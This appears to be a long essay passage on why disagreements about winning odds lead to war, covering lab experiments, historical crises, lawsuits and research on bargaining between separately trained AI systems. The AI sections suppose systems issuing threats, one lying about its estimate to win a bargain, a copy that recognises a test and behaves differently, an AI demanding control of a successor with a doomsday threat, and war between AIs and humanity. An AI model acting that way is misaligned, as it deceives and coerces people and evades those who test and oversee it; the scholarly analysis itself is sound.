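The lawsuit experiments remove private information. Economists have also run experiments that keep it but control exactly what each player is told, to test whether people draw the inferences that the no-trade theorems require. The experimenter gives the players a shared prior by announcing the odds of every state, then tells each player something different.

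Suppose there are three equally likely states, and A and B can make a bet only if both agree to it.

| State | Result of the bet | What A knows | What B knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A wins 30 from B | The state is 1 or 2 | The state is 1 |
| 2 | B wins 20 from A | The state is 1 or 2 | The state is 2 or 3 |
| 3 | A wins 10 from B | The state is 3 | The state is 2 or 3 |

In state 2, each player expects to gain 5 on average if they consider only their own information. But B would refuse the bet in state 1, so A should realise that B will accept only when A would lose. A should therefore refuse unless the state is 3. B can work this out too, and should refuse whenever A might accept.

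Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014), in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*, had students play games with this structure on computers that hid each payoff until the player moved the mouse over it. The students often bet when they should have refused. Many never looked at the payoffs they needed to work out what their opponent would do. Raising the stakes made little difference to what they looked at or chose.

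Carrillo and Palfrey (2011), in *No Trade*, found a similar failure between buyers and sellers who each had part of the information about an asset's value. In theory they should never have traded, but they traded between about a fifth and a third of the time. Different priors probably don't explain either result, because the players in both experiments knew the odds. Unlike the law students, they also had no side to defend. They failed to infer enough from their opponent's behaviour.

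The same failure can also prevent a fight. In an earlier experiment by Carrillo and Palfrey, *The Compromise Game* (2009), each of two players knew only their own strength. If either chose to fight, the stronger player won the larger prize. If both chose to compromise, each received something in between. A rival's willingness to compromise is a sign of weakness, so the kind of reasoning that rules out fights in the dice game leads everyone to fight in this game's equilibrium. In the laboratory, players often compromised. People who neglect what a rival's choice reveals may therefore fight more or less than theory predicts, depending on whether a fight needs both sides' consent.

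### Overconfidence in a wargame

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson, McDermott and colleagues, 2006) studied a setting closer to an international crisis. Two hundred people played in pairs as leaders of fictional countries disputing a newly discovered source of diamonds. Before playing, each predicted their rank among all 200. Accurate predictions would have averaged about 100, but on average the players expected a better rank. Those who expected to do best were more likely to attack. Men were more overconfident than women and attacked more often.

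A player could have private information about their own skill, which makes the results harder to interpret. Benoît and Dubra (2011) show in *Apparent Overconfidence* that most people can rationally believe they are better than the median if good and bad performers receive different kinds of feedback. But rational players who share a prior cannot, on average, expect a better rank than the average rank. So if the players reported their expected rank rather than their most likely rank, some of them made a mistake or started from an unjustified prior.

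The experiment does not establish that overconfidence caused the attacks. The researchers measured players' confidence rather than assigning it at random, so aggressive people may simply have been more confident. The players also suffered none of the losses of a real war.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

All these experiments were short, and the participants had little reason to explain their thinking to each other. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a Forecasting Research Institute project that gave much more time to people who disagreed.

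In 2023, a study recruited 11 experts who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, discussed it online and in video calls, and looked for questions whose answers might change their minds.

| Group | Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
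| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The participants knew each other's estimates and could ask for the reasons behind them, which is close to the situation in which Aumann's theorem requires agreement. Yet a gap of about 20 percentage points remained.

The researchers concluded that misunderstanding was not the main cause of the disagreement, since each group could describe the other's arguments well. The two groups also expected fairly similar things of AI in the near future. They differed more in general outlook. The sceptics thought that societies usually change slowly and that an extraordinary prediction needs strong evidence, while the concerned group thought past experience was a poor guide to powerful new AI systems. The groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a median chance of 30% that AI would lead to some very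 bad outcome within 1,000 years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing different priors. Nobody assigned the participants a side, and neither group admitted a mistake after long discussion. But Fey and Ramsay could reply that the experts' years in the field gave them information they could not pass on in eight weeks. Some participants may also have been defending a public position. Because the institute chose people for their disagreement, the result doesn't show how often informed people disagree this much.

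New evidence has not resolved the disagreement either. In 2022 the institute had held a larger tournament, in which experts and superforecasters also failed to converge on the risk from AI. When it checked their short-term predictions in 2025, it found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress. For example, the experts had given AI about a 9% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters about 2%, but AI systems reached it that July. Across all the questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, and forecasters who worried more about the long-term risk were neither clearly better nor clearly worse at predicting the near future.

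## What wars and lawsuits show about secrets and differing judgement

Before a war, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can add up to more than one because of either secrets or different priors, so the estimates alone don't show which was the cause. Historians often struggle to establish even what the estimates were. Lindsey (2016), in *Essays on Information and Conflict*, notes that after nearly a century of research, historians still disagree about whether German leaders in 1914 expected a swift, decisive victory in the west. A proper test of the two explanations would also need estimates from crises that ended peacefully, for which the archives are usually thinner.

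When historians do know roughly what each side expected, some further evidence can help to explain the gap.

| Evidence | If secrets caused the gap | If different priors caused it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What each side knew | One side had important facts that the other lacked | Both sides had much the same facts |
| What disclosure would have done | Closed most of the gap | Changed little |
| What neutral experts thought | Those who knew the secret agreed with the side that held it | Experts with the same facts also disagreed |

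Neutral experts also help identify wishful thinking. If they had the same facts as the two governments and agreed with each other, the governments' disagreement probably came from bias. None of this evidence is conclusive. Lipman showed that some arrangement of private information, though perhaps a far-fetched one, can fit almost any record of what two governments believed.

### Russia and Japan in 1904

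Fearon uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show how secrets can produce a disagreement about relative power. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly defeat Japan. On 4 February, at the imperial council that decided on war, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked immediately. If "almost certainly" meant 90%, the two estimates added up to 140%, and no deal was possible unless the two sides' combined losses from fighting would be at least 40% of the value of the prize.

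Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria several times in 1903, but Russia conceded little. The Tsar's advisers did not want a war in Asia, which would divert resources from Europe, but they believed that Japan would not dare to attack. Their mistake was therefore partly about Japan's intentions. They seem to have assumed that Japan saw the odds as they did and would settle for the little a weak state could expect.

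Much of the disagreement came from what Japan knew. Its intelligence service had given it a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region, and Japan had planned its attack around them. It also knew much better than any European power how much a decade of reform and training had improved its army.

Japan would have had difficulty disclosing why it thought the odds were even. Russia had no reason to believe Japanese boasts about the army. Japan's estimate also depended on striking first, so revealing the plan would have reduced its chance of success and could have made the estimate wrong.

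Most European observers shared Russia's view even though they weren't judging their own armies, which suggests that Russian leaders were not simply flattering themselves. But this agreement doesn't show that Russian leaders had judged the evidence well. The observers didn't know Japan's secrets either, and they may have shared a prejudice against Asian armies.

The British case is more informative. Britain had recently become Japan's ally, and Fearon notes that the British knew more than other Europeans about Japan's capabilities and organisation. They presumably began with much the same assumptions as other Europeans, so their better understanding of Japan suggests a difference in information. But Britain may have chosen the alliance partly because it already thought highly of Japan, which weakens the comparison.

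Secrets also don't explain everything Russia missed. Japan had defeated China in 1895, and its troops had fought alongside Russian ones in China in 1900. The Russian government was also well placed to discover the weaknesses of its own forces in the Far East. Fearon's explanation works best for Japan's plan of attack and the quality of its training. Russia probably missed the rest because it gave too little weight to evidence it had or could have obtained.

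Japan's victory does not show which estimate was right, since a side with an even chance wins half the time.

### July 1914

It is less clear that the governments of 1914 disagreed about who would win. When Russia ordered general mobilisation, which was certain to bring a European war, both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated. This looks like mutual optimism, but Debs (2020) interprets it differently in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*.

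In Fey and Ramsay's theorem, a rival's willingness to fight is a sign of its strength. Debs points out that a country may also attack because it has high resolve, meaning that it cares enough about the dispute to accept the damage of war even if it will probably lose. An opponent that sees it choose war cannot tell whether the reason is strength or resolve.

Suppose B has private news about the balance of power that is equally likely to be good or bad for B. A would win 30% of the time if the news is good for B and 70% if it is bad. A has no private information, so it starts by putting its own chance of winning at 50%.

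- If B fights only when its news is good, A's estimate falls to 30% once B chooses war. B's own estimate is 70%, so the two add up to 100%.
- If B also fights whenever its resolve is high, which is true half the time whatever its news, the chance that its news is good is only 2/3 when it fights. A's estimate falls to about 43%. If B's news really is good, the two estimates add up to 113%.

Some mutual optimism can therefore survive even when both sides share a prior and know that the other has chosen to fight.

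Debs argues that Russian officials in 1914 were not confident of victory but preferred war because their resolve was high. German and French leaders celebrated because they believed that their enemy's decision justified their own plans to attack. If so, a celebration is poor evidence that a government expected to win. Public predictions of victory are also weak evidence, because leaders who privately expect a hard war still have reason to promise a quick one, to raise morale and protect their honour.

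Fearon's evidence from the crisis also concerns willingness to fight. On 21 July the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military action against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect. The German chancellor avoided asking directly what Britain would do, because he did not want to reveal how firmly Germany supported Austria. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have realised until 29 July that he needed to give a stronger warning. These secrets and bluffs concerned what each government would fight for, and they don't show that the governments had different priors about who would win.

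Snyder (2014), in *Better Now Than Later*, asks why all the continental great powers saw 1914 as a favourable moment for war. He thinks the answer reveals the limits of rationalist explanations. According to SIWPS's summary, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I*, his explanation is that worries about alliances and domestic political conditions shaped each power's calculations.

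A state may think the moment is favourable for war without thinking it has a good chance of winning. Two rivals might each put their own chances at 50% now and 40% in three years. They agree about today's odds and disagree only about which of them will gain strength relative to the other, so both prefer an early war to a late one. Each may also fear that its rival, once stronger, will break any deal. The record of 1914 could therefore contain a real difference in judgement that does not appear in estimates of who would win that year.

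### Wars between unequal sides

When Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, most Europeans thought Japan was much weaker. Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, lists other wars in which the stronger side was obvious, including the Soviet Union against Finland in 1939, the United States against Japan in 1941, and the United States against Iraq in 1990 and 2003. By a standard index of material capabilities, the stronger side in each war had at least three times the resources of the weaker side, and in one case 77 times.

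Debs explains such wars with private information. The strong side hopes that its enemy will collapse in the first battle, which would make later concessions unnecessary. The weak side hopes to survive that battle and then find that its enemy lacks the resolve to continue. Each side sees a way it could win because each is uncertain about something different. Debs applies this explanation to the Pacific War of 1941 to 1945.

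Todd Sechser had explained a similar pattern in 2010 with different priors. In his model, the weak state thinks another confrontation with the strong one is more likely than the strong state does, so it fights to earn a reputation for toughness. Debs objects that it isn't clear why the weak state should believe this, which is the same complaint Fey and Ramsay made about Smith and Stam. Sechser's and Debs's models both lead to wars between unequal states, so observing such wars doesn't help us choose between them.

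When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, most outside analysts expected a quick Russian victory, Debs reports. Russia had about five times Ukraine's material capabilities, according to the index's figures for 2016. But the attack on Kyiv failed, and the war was still going on two years later.

Debs points out that most Western analysts had also expected Vladimir Putin to win, so his confidence alone is weak evidence of irrationality, although some commentators blamed the invasion of Ukraine on his state of mind. The forecasts are less useful for deciding whether secrets or differing priors are the better explanation. The majority might have lacked private information about how well Ukraine could resist, or might have relied too heavily on counts of weapons and soldiers. Comparing analysts who had access to Ukrainian plans with those who did not would help to separate these explanations,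 as the British exception does for 1904.

The wars of 1904 and 2022 don't show that experts usually overrate the stronger side. These wars are memorable partly because the favourite did badly. When everyone correctly expects the stronger side to win, the weaker side may give way without a war.

### Secret alliances

Statistical studies can include crises that ended peacefully, but they need a proxy for leaders' beliefs. Several have measured uncertainty instead. Lindsey's review cites Reed (2003), who treated near-equality in military power as a sign of uncertainty and found it associated with more war. Bas and Schub (2014) used a measure based on the global balance of power and found greater uncertainty associated with less conflict. Neither result is much evidence about optimism, since two uncertain governments can agree that the odds are even.

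In a later study, *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016), Bas and Schub examined secret alliances, a kind of private information that historians can now identify. A state with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises, so the opponent should tend to be too optimistic. Bas and Schub found that secret alliances were associated with a higher risk of conflict. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, the reasoning is that bargaining fails when a state's hidden capabilities are greater than its opponent expects.

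A side can correctly allow for the possibility that its opponent has a secret advantage and still be too optimistic in a particular case. Suppose B would win 40% of the time alone and 60% of the time with a secret ally, and A thinks there is a one-in-four chance that B has one. A then puts its own chance of winning at 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%. If B does have an ally, B puts its own chance at 60%, and the two estimates add up to 115%.

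Lindsey raises several objections to the study as a test of this mechanism. States that make secret alliances may already be planning to attack, which would produce the same association. Secret alliances could also lead to war in other ways. A state with a secret ally might also overrate the help it will get, which would make some of its optimism irrational. The same problems affect Lai (2004), who found that crises more often end in war when states mobilise in secret.

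These studies provide some evidence that secrets contribute to war. They do not test whether different priors do, because they compare cases with and without a particular secret and do not measure any other source of disagreement.

### Admirals who could sail away

Lindsey's own study avoids measuring beliefs by looking at naval battles in the age of sail, when an admiral who disliked the odds could usually try to leave. Retreat gave the enemy only empty sea, and navies seldom punished it. In 1690, for example, the Earl of Torrington had 56 English and Dutch ships against 75 French ones and decided with his officers not to fight. Queen Mary ordered him to fight anyway. He lost badly, but a court martial acquitted him.

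In a battle that both admirals chose to fight, the one with fewer guns could have sailed away. If he was rational, he stayed because he knew of some advantage not reflected in the gun count, such as a better-trained crew. Under Lindsey's model, the visible balance of strength should therefore not help predict the result of such battles. It should help when one side was trapped, protecting a convoy, under orders to fight, or caught while fleeing.

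Lindsey tested this on 92 battles that the British fought between 1650 and 1833 in which each side had at least four ships. Both sides had chosen to fight in 34 of them, while at least one side had not in the other 58. He measured strength by the number of guns where he could and otherwise by the number of ships. He measured success by the share of the enemy's ships that each side captured or sank.

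In the 58 battles that at least one side had not chosen, a fleet with 60% of the total strength captured or sank about 15 percentage points more of the enemy's ships than a fleet with 50%. In the 34 battles that both sides had chosen, the difference was only about one point. The abstract of the published article, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *British naval commanders were somewhat rational in avoiding battles* (2019), reports the same pattern. The contrast between the two groups is unlikely to be due to chance, but 34 battles are too few to rule out a moderate effect of visible strength when both sides chose to fight.

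Poor measurement is unlikely to explain the contrast, since the same gun counts predicted the outcomes of the other battles well. The result is also hard to reconcile with the idea that admirals were badly deluded. If weaker fleets had stayed to fight out of baseless confidence, they should have lost more often, and the gun counts would have predicted those losses.

Lindsey concludes that the admirals' optimism was mostly rational and came from private information. But their advantages need not have been secret. Both admirals may have known, for example, about a well-trained crew that does not appear in Lindsey's data. If they agreed on everything they could see and differed only slightly in how they judged it, they would both choose to fight only when the contest was close, because otherwise one of them would leave. Close contests are hard to predict, so the gun count would again be of little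 use. Small differences in priors could produce the pattern that Lindsey found. His test is good evidence against large errors of judgement, but weaker evidence that the remaining disagreements came from secrets.

It is also uncertain how far the result extends to the outbreak of war. Admirals could learn from a long record of similar battles, which should have made their judgements more alike. A government considering war usually has fewer comparable cases, and it often has to give up something valuable to avoid fighting.

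### Why some lawsuits go to trial

Economists who study lawsuits have had much the same argument. Fearon notes that early studies explained trials by the parties' divergent expectations about what the court would do. Later work attributed the divergence to private information about the strength of each side's case.

The two explanations for trials, private information and differing judgement, imply that different cases will reach court. If a claim is for $100,000 and each side's legal costs are $10,000, the parties have a reason to go to trial when the plaintiff rates their own chance of winning more than 20 percentage points higher than the defendant does.

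If both lawyers see the same evidence and make independent errors in judging it, their estimates are unlikely to differ that much in a very strong or very weak case, where there is little room for doubt. Most trials will therefore come from close cases, and plaintiffs will win about half of them.

Suppose instead that only the defendant knows whether it was careless. The plaintiff thinks it equally likely that the defendant was careless or careful, and would win 80% of the time against a careless defendant and 20% of the time against a careful one. A careless defendant would pay up to $90,000 to avoid a trial, and a careful one up to $30,000. The plaintiff can make one settlement demand.

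| Demand | What happens | Average result for the plaintiff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $30,000 | Both kinds of defendant pay | $30,000 |
| $90,000 | Careless defendants pay and careful ones go to trial | $50,000 |

The plaintiff makes the higher demand. Only careful defendants go to trial, so plaintiffs win 20% of trials, although they would have won half of all claims if none had settled. If the plaintiff had the secret instead, the strong claims would go to court, and plaintiffs would win most trials.

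A researcher who knew how strong the settled claims were could compare them with those that went to trial. Win rates alone are harder to interpret. An insurer that fears setting a bad precedent may settle its weak cases and fight only its strong ones, which would lower plaintiffs' win rate at trial even if neither side had private information.

Courts can also order each side to hand over its documents, whereas no one can make two rival governments do so. If secrets are what prevent settlement, such orders should lead many parties to settle. They should have less effect where the parties disagree about how a judge will see the same file, as the students in the mock lawsuits did.

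## Arguments about AI systems trained separately

Developers can train an AI system twice to see whether it would judge an enemy differently, a test historians cannot run on governments. Developers also know beforehand that some of what shapes the result is arbitrary. Researchers have therefore asked whether systems from different companies or states could enter a crisis with different priors, and whether they would handle that difference any better than governments do.

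In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group in London, warned of a "prior selection problem", in which separately built AI systems may adopt different reasonable priors, with no neutral rule for choosing among them. Clifton sees no reason to expect such systems to share a prior unless their developers coordinate. A neural network's "beliefs" may be a complicated property of the whole network that nobody chose.

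The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* suggests that differences between separately trained systems might come from random initialisation, the arbitrary numbers a network starts with before training, or from incidental features of the training, such as which other agents a system practised against. Two groups of systems could each cooperate among themselves and still fail to cooperate with each other. Training may not reveal this problem, because a system usually does well with partners like those it trained with.

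The article compares separate training to upbringing. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers by Western university students usually fall between 42% and 48%, but across fifteen small-scale societies they ranged from 25% to 57%. These differences only suggest that upbringing affects what people expect, since people may instead differ in what they think is fair.

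### A threat that one side takes for a bluff

Clifton's main example is a threat. One system, Threatener, demands resources from another, Target. Suppose that if Target gives in, it loses 25 and Threatener gains 25. If Threatener carries out the threat, Target loses 100 and Threatener loses 10. Threatener may have bound itself to carry out the threat or may be bluffing, and it would send the same message either way.

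Target should give in if it thinks Threatener is more than 25% likely to be committed, because it would then lose more than 25 on average by refusing. A committed Threatener should make the threat only if it expects Target to give in.

| What Threatener thinks Target's estimate is | Target's actual estimate | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 40% | Target gives in |
| 15% | 15% | Threatener makes no threat |
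| 15% | 40% | Threatener makes no threat, though it would have worked |
| 40% | 15% | Target refuses, and Threatener carries out the threat |

If the two systems had agreed on any prior, Threatener would never have carried out a threat. But agreeing on one is itself a bargaining problem, since an estimate above 25% favours Threatener and one below it favours Target. Suppose they average their figures of 40% and 15%. The result is 27.5%, so Target has to give in. If Target falsely reports 5%, the average drops to 22.5% and Target keeps its resources.

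Clifton suggests that developers could instead agree beforehand on a formula for how well an estimate fits the data both systems have seen, and have the systems adopt the best-fitting estimate. This removes the incentive to lie. But two systems in a new kind of crisis may have little relevant data, in which case the result would depend heavily on the details of the formula. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the difficulty as "incompatibility problems all the way down", because systems that cannot bargain successfully would have to bargain over how to fix that. The Center therefore argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev could not have been sure of resolving the Cuban missile crisis.

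Developers may find it easier to agree than their systems will, because they don't yet know which arrangement would favour them. They cannot easily set their systems' priors directly, but they could coordinate on rewards and training environments, or build one system together. This advantage shrinks as they learn more about the goals their systems will have and how each arrangement would turn out.

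The disaster in the last row of the table depends on hidden facts. Target doesn't know whether Threatener is committed, and Threatener is wrong about Target's estimate. In the comments on Clifton's post, a reader argued that the problem arises only because the systems don't know whom they are facing. That is right in this example, since a Threatener that could see Target's estimate of 15% would make no threat.

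### Observations that fit several rivals

Watching a rival for longer may not correct a mistaken prior about it. Clifton explains in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (2021) that several models of an agent can predict exactly the same behaviour. The agent is then unidentifiable, meaning that an observer cannot tell which model is correct, however much of that behaviour they see. With weak identifiability, the models' predictions differ, but so little that a realistic amount of data cannot tell the models apart.

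Clifton's example uses the ultimatum game with a pot of size 1. A player called the Responder regards any offer below 0.4 as unfair and has rejected every offer below 0.2. There are two explanations:

- The Responder mostly dislikes unfairness. It counts an unfair offer as 0.15 worse than its face value, and expects rejecting it to bring 0.05 in better offers later.
- The Responder mostly wants a reputation for toughness. Unfairness costs it only 0.05, and it expects 0.15 from its reputation.

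Both explanations imply that the Responder rejects offers below 0.2, so observing more of these games can't help tell them apart. Suppose a Proposer then makes the Responder an offer in a game that both know will never be repeated. Reputation no longer matters, so the Responder will accept any offer above 0.15 if it dislikes unfairness, and any offer above 0.05 if it wanted a reputation. A Proposer who is 90% sure of the reputation explanation expects 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 from offering just over 0.05 and 0.85 from offering just over 0.15. It therefore makes the lower offer, and if the Responder dislikes unfairness, both get nothing.

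The same difficulty arose when intelligence reports fitted two explanations of a missile's performance. Clifton adds that the difficulty is worse with strategic agents, because they may hide their motives on purpose and because each may be modelling the other's model of it. But the example needs an extreme prior, as Clifton acknowledges. With these numbers, the Proposer makes the riskier offer only if it is more than about 89% sure of the wrong explanation. If it also lost 1 when its offer was rejected, as it might in a war, it would have to be about 95% sure. A Proposer that takes its uncertainty seriously will usually make the safer offer.

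### Shared facts and different forecasts

Two systems could also disagree about who would win a war without being wrong about each other. Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 100, and war would cost each of them 20. They have read the same files and examined the same weapons, and each knows the other's forecast. But they have different world models, meaning learned representations of how their surroundings work and what actions will lead to. A's world model gives A a 75% chance of winning, and B's gives B a 75% chance. Each therefore expects to gain 55 from war and will accept no less in a settlement, so no division of the prize satisfies both.

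The philosopher Simon Goldstein comes closest to this case in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which is about conflict between humans and AI systems with human-level power. He argues that the outcome of such a war would be hard to predict, because there is no track record and nobody knows how to estimate an AI system's chance of victory from its score on a multiple-choice test. Much of the fighting might also be digital, and weapons that harm people may not affect software. AI systems can also behave unpredictably in unfamiliar conditions.

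Goldstein recognises that a war can be hard to predict without the two sides disagreeing, since both might find it hard in the same way. He therefore adds that humans and AIs may have "very different epistemologies", meaning different ways of analysing the same data. He also expects humans to be overconfident, because many will assume that AI systems can never be more than docile servants.

In his version of the bargaining model, war destroys a fixed share of the resources. If that share is 20% and humans are certain they would win, they demand at least 80% of the total. If the AI side gives itself more than a 25% chance of winning, it expects to get more from war than the remaining 20%, so there is no deal, even if it thinks it will probably lose.

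Goldstein presents his analysis as covering rational parties, but humans who overlook evidence that AIs can fight are making an error. His claim that humans and AIs analyse data differently is closer to a claim about different priors, but he gives little evidence for it. AI systems that learn from human writing might well forecast as humans do. Researchers have begun to measure how far AI models' judgements differ. One remedy Goldstein proposes is to design AI systems that analyse information in similar ways to humans.

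### What inspection could settle

Optimists point out that AI systems may be able to open themselves to inspection in ways that governments cannot. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, start from Slantchev and Tarar's model of a crisis, in which one country doesn't know whether the other is strong. In their version, the second country also has a weak point in one of two places, and inspectors measuring its army would discover where. A strong country may therefore refuse inspection and end up at war, even though it could have proved its strength.

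Di Giovanni and Clifton propose a program that discloses private information only to a rival whose own program will disclose in return and keep to an agreed outcome. If each program always had to determine what the other would do first, neither would finish, so each cooperates unconditionally with a small probability. They prove that conditional disclosure can in principle support every efficient outcome that leaves each player at least as well off as it would be if the others punished it.

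Each system might place a copy of itself in the same secure box. The copies could read each other's code but could not act outside the box, and they would report only what both sides' commitments allowed. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents.

Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge that no current AI system or human institution is transparent enough for this. A system would need to prove that the code it showed was the code it ran. Separately trained systems might also be unable to read each other's commitments, which may be spread through millions of numbers in a network. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that revealing source code may be impractical and that the two sides' commitments may be incompatible.

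Even perfect inspection removes only private information. In Di Giovanni and Clifton's model, the countries share a common prior, so they agree on the odds once the second country has proved its strength. A and B have already disclosed everything about their forces, but their demands still add up to 110.

Inspection could still help in other ways. It would prevent the disaster in the threat example by showing Threatener what Target believed. It could also help with weak identifiability, because a Proposer could try out a copy of the Responder in one-off games. The copy might recognise the test, however, and behave differently. Inspection might also reveal whether A's forecast rests on a mistake. Fey and Ramsay proved that an observer cannot tell bad reasoning from an unusual prior by looking at a government's choices, but an inspector who could follow the reasoning might be able to.

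### Learning from a rival's forecast

A and B could treat each other's forecasts as evidence. If A considers B a competent forecaster, B's view that A has only a 25% chance of winning should make A less confident. Because war is costly, a small adjustment may be enough. A deal becomes possible once both lower their estimates of their own chances from 75% to 70%, a tenth of the way towards the other's view. The more they disagree and the less war costs, the larger the adjustment must be. If each gave itself a 90% chance and war cost each only 5, both would have to move 44% of the way.

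This is probably the most promising answer to the purer case, but how much B's forecast should count depends on how reliable A thinks B is, and that judgement is part of A's prior. A system could therefore obey Bayes's rule and still give a rival's forecast no weight. Also, if systems are known to defer to confident rivals, a developer has a reason to build a confident one.

An AI system has a further reason to doubt its prior if it knows that the prior came from a random seed, the number that fixes its random initialisation. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors used an imaginary coin toss, but the choice of seed is an actual random draw. Suppose A's developer retrained it from a hundred different seeds, and these versions gave A a 62% chance of winning on average. If B's developer did the same and got 62% for B, and each system adopted its average, their forecasts would add up to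 124%. Each would then demand 42, leaving 16 to share.

Few developers could afford to train a leading system a hundred times. Averaging also removes only the variation caused by the random seed. If all hundred versions of A estimated 75% because of the data A's developer had chosen, A could argue that its data were better. A system may also not be disposed to question its prior. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks advanced systems might reason their way to terms that both can accept, but sees no guarantee that training will select for this.

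More recent work on agreement drops the assumption of a shared prior. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* rejects it as too strong for humans and AIs, or even for two humans. It defines a distance between priors, which is zero exactly when a common prior exists, and studies what approximate agreement requires when the distance may be greater than zero. This approach suits a person and an assistant who both want to agree, but it gives a rival no reason to abandon a forecast that supports its demands.

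### A shared system that settles bets

A and B might not need to agree if a single AI system acted for both. Economists since Harsanyi have usually advised that such a system maximise a sum of the two parties' utilities with fixed weights. Critch and Russell (2017) show in *Servant of Many Masters* that this is a mistake when the parties have different beliefs.

In one example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Neither cares about the colour. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this policy, but no robot with fixed weights can follow it.

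Critch and Russell prove that if a policy cannot be improved for one party without hurting the other, then after each observation it must multiply each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what happened. (The weights below are rescaled to add up to 100%.) Critch (2017) had already derived the same rule in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*.

| Step | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
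| Starting weight | 50% | 50% |
| Probability given to what happens first | 75% | 25% |
| New weight | 75% | 25% |
| Probability given to what happens next | 40% | 80% |
| New weight | 60% | 40% |

In the first step, 50 × 0.75 and 50 × 0.25 are in the ratio 3 to 1. In the second, 75 × 0.4 = 30 and 25 × 0.8 = 20, a ratio of 3 to 2. The system then chooses the action with the highest weighted total, using each party's own beliefs to calculate the action's value to that party.

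Critch and Russell hope that such policies would make rival nations more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race each other to build one. But the policy is a contingent settlement, and they note that the parties must remain willing to uphold it after its bets have been settled, which a nation that had kept its own army might not be. This danger is smaller if both nations have handed their means of fighting to the shared system, but that requires a great deal of trust at the start. Critch and Russell also assume that each party knows the other's prior.

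The rule multiplies a party's weight by its probabilities and its utilities, so a larger probability has the same effect as a stronger preference. This suggests treating differences in probability as differences in values. Suppose A thinks a missile is 75% likely to work and cares equally about what it gets in either case. A will bet as it would if it thought the chance was 50% but cared three times as much about what it gets if the missile works. B, who puts the chance at 25%, acts as though it cares more about what it gets if the missile fails. They can trade as people with different tastes do, with A taking more of the prize if the missile works and B taking more if it fails.

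As with other contingent settlements, the trade has to be tied to an observable event that both systems think the war would depend on. Systems with very different world models may not agree on one.

### Making conflict less destructive

Another approach reduces the damage from disagreement without resolving it. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they started with. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study programs that can read each other's code and renegotiate if their demands are incompatible.

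In one example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting. One principal values the first slot at 3 and the second at 1, and the other values them at 1 and 3. Both value a third slot at 1, and not meeting is worth 0 to either. If each assistant insists on its own principal's favourite, the meeting doesn't happen. Renegotiation lets them keep those demands but fall back on the third slot if the demands clash.

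DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each is willing to renegotiate far enough to guarantee itself at least the lowest payoff it could get from any efficient outcome, which here is 1. The players can have different and inaccurate beliefs about which program the other will use. But the theorem assumes that both know what every outcome is worth to each of them, so it doesn't cover a disagreement about who would win a war.

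The guarantee is also modest. It only protects a player from outcomes worse than its worst efficient outcome, which in a dispute over a prize is surrendering everything without a fight. This protection is valuable if war would destroy far more than the prize, but it doesn't help A, which values war at 55 and surrender at 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues mention replacing a war with a lottery that gives A the territory with the probability that A would have won. A and B cannot agree on that probability, and both would reject a lottery at even odds, which is worth only 50 to each. DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026) describes another option, in which the parties honour the result of a simulated war. If A and B both trust the simulator, each thinks its own chance of winning is 75% and values the simulation at 75. But someone has to build a world model into the simulator,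 and if both parties can work out beforehand that the simulator gives them even odds, the simulation is no better than the lottery.

Two sides need fewer shared beliefs to limit a war than to replace it. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI demands half the control over a successor system, and its rival demands 80% and threatens to use a doomsday device. They keep their demands but agree that if talks fail, they will fight without such devices. Suppose a similar agreement reduced what A and B would each lose by fighting from 20 to 5. Each would then value war at 70 instead of 55. Both expect to gain, however much they disagree about the odds, as long as neither thinks the limits would reduce its own chance of winning.

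Reducing the losses from war can also lead the sides to fight. Suppose A and B each give themselves a 65% chance of winning. If each would lose 20 by fighting, together they would demand 90 of the 100 at stake, which leaves room for a deal. If each would lose only 5, they would demand 120. DiGiovanni proposes that the parties commit to bargaining as though their losses from war would be as large as before. Whether each would choose to do so is partly an open question. The known results assume that the parties commit at the same time, hold certain beliefs about rivals who refuse to take part, and can each verify how the other would have behaved in different circumstances.

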